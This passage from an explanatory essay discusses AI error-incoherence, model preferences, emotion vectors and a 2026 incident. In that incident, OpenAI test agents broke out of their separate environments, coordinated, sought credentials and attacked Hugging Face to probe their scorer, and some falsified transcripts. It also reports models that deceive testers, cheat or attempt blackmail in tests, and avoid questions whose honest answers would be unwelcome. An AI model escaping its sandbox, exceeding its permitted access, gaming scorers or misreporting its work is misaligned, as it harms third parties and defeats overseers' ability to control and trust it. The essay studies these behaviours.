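When there are many tasks, error-incoherence does add information to the average score. Suppose two agents each pass half of their attempts overall. If one always passes the same half of the tasks and always fails the rest, its error-incoherence is 0. If the other passes every task half the time, its error-incoherence is 0.5. A user could learn which tasks not to give the first agent, but couldn't predict whether the second would pass any particular attempt.

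Replying under the post, one of the authors agreed about the broken model and said that the score is undefined for a rock until someone gives the rock an objective. The author thought the nearly perfect system would be good to have, because any unintended goal it pursued would change from one run to the next. Another commenter added that rocks are irrelevant to the question of how very capable systems fail. These replies are fair, but they only work if we also know how large the total error is and how much harm each error does.

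Harm depends on capability as well as coherence. Another commenter on the post imagines a young civilisation of orcas and supposes that a nematode worm is more coherent than a human. The orcas would still be much safer living near the worm than near the human. People are inconsistent by almost any standard, yet they have driven other species to extinction.

Some behaviour should also vary. In the chimpanzees' matching game, for example, a good player had to be unpredictable, so perfect play would look incoherent if a researcher marked one button as correct. Hägele and colleagues used tasks with definite targets, so this doesn't undermine their results, but it limits where others can use the measure.

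RobertM also complains that the paper leaves out systems that deceive their testers. The author replied that such a system would consistently bring about an outcome nobody wanted, which counts as bias. That is true once the system acts on its goal, but if it behaves well whenever it is being tested, testers will see only its unintentional mistakes, which may vary a great deal. A commenter who defends the research argues that a capable system with the wrong goal should usually fail in a consistent way, so inconsistent failures are evidence against that kind of danger, though the commenter considers this evidence extremely weak.

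### What the authors changed

One author accepted part of the criticism in a reply under the post. The author wrote that the word "coherence" had caused confusion because it also suggests making few errors, or making related errors within a single run, and that "cross-sample error-consistency" would have been more precise. The author also acknowledged that some of the writing overstated what the results imply for AI safety, especially for superintelligence.

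In another reply, a member of the team apologised for the blog post, which the team had written more hastily than the paper, but defended the paper. They argued that companies work hard to reduce their systems' total error but put no meaningful pressure on how that error divides into bias and variance. The team then changed the wording in both the post and the paper to "error-incoherence".

The revised blog post still calls the results "a piece of evidence" that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the pursuit of goals nobody trained for. In its example, an AI meant to run a nuclear power station gets distracted by French poetry, and the reactor melts down.

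Hägele and colleagues make an exception for badly chosen training goals. If developers reward the wrong thing, a system that learns perfectly what was rewarded will make the same error every time. The researchers don't think their tasks contained much of this kind of error, but they worry that it would come to dominate as other kinds shrink. A customer-service system could become very consistent at closing complaints without solving them, and the robot that learned to look for green things instead of exits would be consistent in the same way.

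### Longer tasks

One commenter on the post found the premise ridiculous, because AI companies compete to build systems that can stay on course for longer. The usual measure of this is the "50% time horizon" from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. It is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that a model completes half the time.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) estimated a time horizon of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. A correction in March 2026 lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview with a time horizon of at least 16 hours, but METR says measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

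The time horizon reflects the ability to keep a long series of steps directed at one result. In this sense, more capable AI systems have become more coherent. This is compatible with what Hägele and colleagues found, because a system can make fewer errors without its remaining errors becoming more consistent.

Suppose a task consists of many steps, a system gets each step right with probability p, and a single mistake ruins the task. The system completes n steps with probability pⁿ. Its chance of finishing falls to 50% at about 69 steps if p is 99%, and at about 693 steps if p is 99.9%. The more accurate system can handle tasks ten times as long, even if its mistakes are just as random. Real agents can sometimes notice a mistake and recover, so this is only a rough picture.

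A 50% horizon also doesn't show whether a system always completes the same half of the tasks at that length and never the others, or has an even chance on each. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released over 24 months and found large gains in accuracy but only small gains in reliability. Their overall reliability score combines consistency with how well an agent copes with faults and rewording and how well it predicts its own failures, so it doesn't measure consistency alone. It also doesn't separate bias from variance.

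People combine sustained effort with unpredictable failure too. A student can work towards a medical degree for six years and miss an exam because she misread the timetable. Her years of work are good evidence that she has a stable goal, and the missed exam barely weakens that evidence, so an observer who counted only her errors would learn little about what she wants.

Nobody seems to have repeated the study by Hägele and colleagues on newer models. A repeat would be most useful on tasks that take many hours, because an agent would have time to notice its own mistakes, and a consistent unintended goal, if it had one, would be more likely to show.

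## Drives, emotions and preferences in current AI systems

Error-incoherence measures whether a system's mistakes repeat, not what the system tends to seek or avoid. Researchers have studied these tendencies more directly in language models, which are among the most capable systems that did not evolve. But language models learn from human writing and may have inherited any human-like behaviour from it, so such behaviour is weak evidence about non-human minds in general.

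*Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) explains how this inheritance could work. Developers first train a model to predict the next words in a vast collection of text, mostly written by people. A frustrated customer writes differently from a satisfied one, so representing emotions helps the model predict what each will write. Developers then train the model to write the part of a helpful assistant. They can't specify what the assistant should do in every situation, so in the situations they don't cover, the model draws on what it has learned about people.

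If a model avoids boring work, for example, that doesn't show that a mind with no exposure to humans would avoid it. A trait that people lack would be slightly better evidence, because it would have appeared despite the model's training on human text, though later training might have produced it. Inheritance also weakens the dominance argument, because a designed system could pick up something like anger or ambition from the writing of humans, who did evolve.

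### Fitting utilities to a model's choices

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested whether a single ranking could explain a model's choices. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and repeatedly asked 23 models which of two outcomes they would prefer, presenting each pair in both orders. They recorded how often each model chose each outcome.

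They then assumed that an outcome's utility varies a little each time the model considers it, following a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The probability that the model chooses x over y is then

P(x over y) = Φ((μx − μy) ÷ √(σx² + σy²))

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. A computer adjusts the means and variances until they match the recorded choices as closely as possible.

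Suppose a parrot has a mean utility of 1, a kayak 0 and a parking fine −1, each with a variance of 0.5. The model should choose the parrot over the kayak with probability Φ(1), or 84%, and the kayak over the fine equally often. It should choose the parrot over the fine with probability Φ(2), or 98%. If it instead usually chose the fine over the parrot, its preferences would be circular, and no set of means could fit all three results. The researchers therefore checked how well the fitted utilities predicted the model's choices.

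The predictions became more accurate as models got larger, and circular preferences became rarer. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled sets of three outcomes formed a circle, compared with the 25% expected from random choices.

This somewhat supports the idea that more capable systems have more coherent preferences. But people broadly agree about many outcomes, and a larger model may only have learned their shared ranking better. Mazeika and colleagues found that the utilities of different models became more alike as the models grew, and suspect that overlapping training data is the reason.

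### Answers that change with the wording

Averaging a model's choices over both orders of the options can hide instability. A model that always picks whichever option comes first will choose each outcome half the time, so it will look indifferent between them. Averaging is a reasonable way to estimate an average preference, but it doesn't show how reliable a single answer is.

*Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) tested 30 models for this instability by having them choose between short-term and long-term options. Some models' choices depended on which option came first. Changing the scenario around the choice shifted some models' choices by more than 20 percentage points and barely affected others. According to the paper, a model whose choice flips with the order or the labels "is not expressing a preference".

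That standard is strict. People's choices in the disease problem also changed with the wording, but few would conclude that people have no preferences about deaths. An unstable answer may mean that a preference is weak or depends on context. A model whose answer changes when two options are presented in the opposite order has shown no preference between them, but it may still have strong preferences about other options.

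The two findings are compatible, because a model can rank options consistently on average and still give unreliable individual answers. Asking a model once whether it would rather be switched off or retrained therefore tells us very little about its preferences.

### Boring work

Most of these questions concern stated preferences, meaning what a model answers when its answer has no consequences. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) made 20 models carry out whatever they chose. In one experiment, a model chose between doing a certain number of items and doing twice as many. Some tasks were tedious, such as converting temperatures or sorting words alphabetically, and others were creative, such as writing metaphors or crossword clues.

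Models chose the shorter version of a task more often when the task was tedious, and more capable models showed a larger difference. *Social Priors* (2026) calls tedium the largest known preference in this field. Wang and colleagues also found large position biases in several models and corrected for them statistically. They found fewer circular preferences in more capable models. They cite another study of revealed preferences by Yamin and colleagues that found only moderate coherence.

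Wang and colleagues think training objectives don't easily explain the dislike of tedium, since developers often reward models for doing tedious tasks. Human writing could explain it, because people often complain about such work. The models may also have been avoiding mistakes, since each extra temperature is another chance to be wrong and a metaphor can't be incorrect.

In another experiment, models chose which of two questions to answer. They strongly avoided questions to which an honest answer would be unwelcome. The effect was 310 Elo points, which corresponds to choosing the other question about 86% of the time, all else equal. Someone who saw only the answers would not notice this avoidance, because a model that can pick a different question never has to flatter anyone.

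Models also nearly always preferred questions that called for the kind of text they write when free to write anything. Wang and colleagues call this "leisure" seeking (the quotation marks are theirs). This preference may mean only that a model tends to pick the question that leads to the text it was already most likely to produce.

The dislike of tedium resembles a drive because it influences a model's choices without instruction. But hunger also makes an animal go looking for food. Picking the shorter of two lists doesn't show that a model would do anything to escape boring work when nobody offers it a choice.

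### Preferences that don't motivate

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether models work harder for outcomes they prefer. They first fitted utilities to seven models' choices, and the resulting rankings predicted about 94% of choices not used in the fitting. The models then wrote essays, translations, grant proposals and reports on technical failures for an imaginary competition. The researchers told them that if the entry won, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome, such as saving lives in a named country.

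Each model did every task twice, once when the prompt promised an outcome the model had ranked high and once when it promised one the model had ranked low. A panel of other models compared the two pieces of work without seeing what the prompt had promised.

| What differed between the two prompts | How often the judges preferred the first |
|---|---|
| A preferred outcome or a less preferred one | 51.2% |
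| An appeal to work hard or no appeal | 76.8% |
| "You are a world-class" writer or "a skilled" one | 61.2% |
| A harmful outcome or no outcome | 40.5% |

The preferred outcome made no reliable difference to the quality of the models' work. The models could do better work, because they did so when the prompt asked for more effort.

This is close to the devaluation test on rats. By that standard, the models' effort was not directed at the promised outcomes. Perhaps the promise of a sponsor was too obviously fictional to affect their effort. Harmful promises did make the work worse, which suggests that models don't ignore this part of the prompt. But training teaches models to avoid harmful requests, so they may react to harmful wording without weighing the outcome.

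Models' preferences seem to affect some of their other behaviour. *Value Leakage* (2026) found that how long models persisted in a task leading to a donation depended on who would receive the money. Zhou and Ackerman cite work by Slama and colleagues in which models' donation advice and refusals matched their preferences. That work found mixed or no effects on task performance. Researchers therefore have to test separately whether a utility function fitted to a set of choices predicts anything else a model does.

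### Human-like biases

Mazeika and colleagues also asked models to choose between $1,000 now and a different amount in up to five years. The models' answers fitted a hyperbolic curve, as people's often do:

value now = amount ÷ (1 + k × delay)

where k measures impatience. This curve can make someone change their mind as a reward gets closer. Suppose k is 1 and the delay is in months. Then $1,500 in a month is worth $750 now, so the person takes $1,000 today. If both payments are a year further away, the $1,000 is worth about $77 and the $1,500 about $107, so the person plans to wait. When the year is up, they will take the $1,000 after all. An exponential curve, which takes off the same percentage each month, never produces this reversal.

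The hyperbolic curve fitted better as models got larger. Defenders of the coherence argument would expect the opposite, because hyperbolic discounting makes preferences reverse over time, and others can exploit that inconsistency. Larger models had fewer circular preferences but appeared to discount the future more as humans do, and closer imitation of people could explain both. The evidence is limited because Mazeika and colleagues excluded models whose answers gave no consistent curve. The earlier payment they offered was also always immediate, so they inferred the reversals from the curve and did not observe them directly.

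Models may also discount future rewards in the same pattern as people, but at a different rate. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Goli and Singh in which models were less patient than people, although those models are now old.

People also tend to favour themselves. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) looks for this bias by asking models to match names with flattering or unflattering words. The researchers told some models their true identity and gave others a false one. This comparison is useful because a model that favours whatever name the prompt gives it is not attached to itself as a person is. They also repeated the test with reworded instructions, since small changes in wording can affect models unpredictably.

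### Finding an emotion inside a model

A model's answers can't show what produced them, so some researchers look at its internal activity. As a model reads each word or part of a word, it produces long lists of numbers called activations. Sofroniew and colleagues looked for patterns in the activations of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that correspond to emotions:

1. They listed 171 words for emotions, such as "calm" and "desperate".
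2. For each word, the model wrote 1,200 short stories in which a character felt that emotion.
3. They recorded the model's activations as it processed the stories, and averaged them for each emotion.
4. They subtracted the average across all the emotions, which left what was distinctive about each one.

Suppose, for example, that activations consisted of only two numbers, averaging (5, 2) for sad stories and (3, 2) for all the stories. The "sad" vector would be the difference, (2, 0), and the model's activity would be "sadder" the further it extended in that direction. The researchers also removed patterns common in unemotional text.

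The vectors responded to meaning as well as to emotional words. For example, when a user mentioned taking a painkiller, activity along some vectors changed with the dose, even though the rest of the sentence stayed the same.

To test whether the vectors affected behaviour, the researchers asked the model to choose between pairs of 64 activities and gave each activity an Elo score. They then repeated the choices while adding an emotion vector to the model's activations (steering) as it read about half of the activities. The "blissful" vector raised the scores of those activities by 212 points on average, and the "hostile" vector lowered them by 303. If the model had previously chosen two activities equally often, it would choose the steered one about 77% of the time with the "blissful" vector and about 15% with the "hostile" vector.

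Sofroniew and colleagues report that the vectors also affected how often the model flattered users, attempted blackmail in tests or cheated to get a good score. These effects are important for the drives claim as applied to machines because they suggest that something which works like an emotion can influence what a model does even if its text contains no emotional language.

*AI shares emotion with humans across languages and cultures* (2025) used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations into separate features, and combined the features linked to an emotion into a vector for steering the model's writing.

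### Whether anything is felt

None of this shows that a model feels anything. The stories were about fictional characters, so the vectors represent the concept of an emotion, regardless of who has it. The vector for sadness becomes active when a user is sad as well as when the assistant's reply ought to sound sad. Sofroniew and colleagues compare the model to an author and the assistant to a character. An author can imagine a character's terror and decide what he does next without being afraid herself.

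The researchers add that the same method could probably find vectors for hunger or sore muscles. A hunger vector would not prove that a language model was hungry. They also found no sign that continuous activity in the model stores a mood for the assistant. The model seems to compute the relevant emotion as needed, and can use earlier parts of the conversation to keep track of it.

The vectors' effect on behaviour doesn't settle whether the system feels anything either. A machine could have the kind of interruption that Simon identified with emotion, whether or not it felt anything. Someone who thinks the right function is enough for feeling will take these results more seriously than someone who thinks feeling requires a living body, but the experiments don't help to choose between those views. Sofroniew and colleagues say that what they call "functional emotions" do not imply any subjective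 experience.

It is also unclear how much the results reveal about human emotion. Stanford's Luo Lab calls it debatable whether a language model's emotional computations can teach us about those in biological brains.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing AI agents on cybersecurity tasks, each in its own closed environment. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, studied the agents' messages and written reasoning.

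METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concluded that the agents in the attack seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the automatic scorer worked. At first they had appeared to be after the answers to their tasks, and The Decoder described the attack that way. Many of the tasks were impossible to complete in the permitted way. The agents had found another way to get the answers but wrongly believed that the scorer would check how they got them.

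METR had an AI system label the apparent motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several.

| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learn about the scorer or get access to it | 97 |
| Find a solution or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Obtain shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Explore in case something useful turned up | 44 |
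| Carry out a task another agent had assigned | 25 |
| Reset the software they were working on | 25 |
| Help other agents | 21 |

The list does not include anger, revenge or the wish for status. The harm seems to have come from agents that were trying to pass a test and treated another company's computers as a means to that end. Pinker and LeCun may be right that a designed system need not crave dominance, but this case shows that a system can do serious damage without that craving. The agents' search for credentials and infrastructure also fits the idea of instrumental goals.

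Self-preservation fits less well, because some agents risked failing their own tasks, or agreed to end their runs early, so that others could learn something. One agent with plenty of its budget left reasoned, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." An agent that cares only about its own score might make that sacrifice once it believes it can no longer pass. Other agents helped when they had nothing to gain, which looks more like loyalty to a group.

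The agents did not plan very carefully either. METR found that they often had no clear idea how the attack would help them and just hoped to find something interesting. Many recognised that the attack was outside their task. One decided to continue after noting that the task was impossible and that its peers were taking part. Another refused to join because it considered the activity malicious.

People behave in all these ways too, so the incident does not show what a mind that had learned nothing from humans would do. Later training may also have contributed. A researcher told METR that the agents had in some cases learned to collaborate with other agents, and OpenAI called the model behind about 95% of the activity the "highly-persistent internal model". The incident is better evidence about the risks of systems people are building now than about intelligence in general.

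### Reading motives from transcripts

The agents wrote their reasoning before they acted, so it is better evidence of why they acted than the explanations angry drivers give afterwards. But the written reasoning may still not be the real cause of an action. Steering can change a model's choices without changing the prompt, and a reader of the transcript might see only a plausible argument for whatever the model chose.

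Most of the roughly 1,300 transcripts were far too long for people to read, so METR relied heavily on summaries by GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. METR found that the model often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and warned that its summaries may be too charitable. Nobody checked the motive labels in detail. Agents had also falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts, although all the cases METR found were obvious tests. The agents were looking for ways to fool the scorer, and only rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people.

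The agents' behavior supports METR's main conclusion. They spent days on separate projects to learn about the scorer, and some gave up their own chances of passing to do so. Agents seeking only the answers would have had little reason to do this, because they already had a way to produce them.

Researchers could test the motive more directly by putting new agents in a similar situation and telling half of them that the scorer ignores how they obtain an answer. If the agents were attacking to learn about the scorer, that half should have much less reason to attack. If that half attacked as often as the other, the reasons in the agents' transcripts would be a poor guide to what was driving them. Researchers can't easily run this test on the model mainly responsible, because OpenAI has deactivated it and restricted access.
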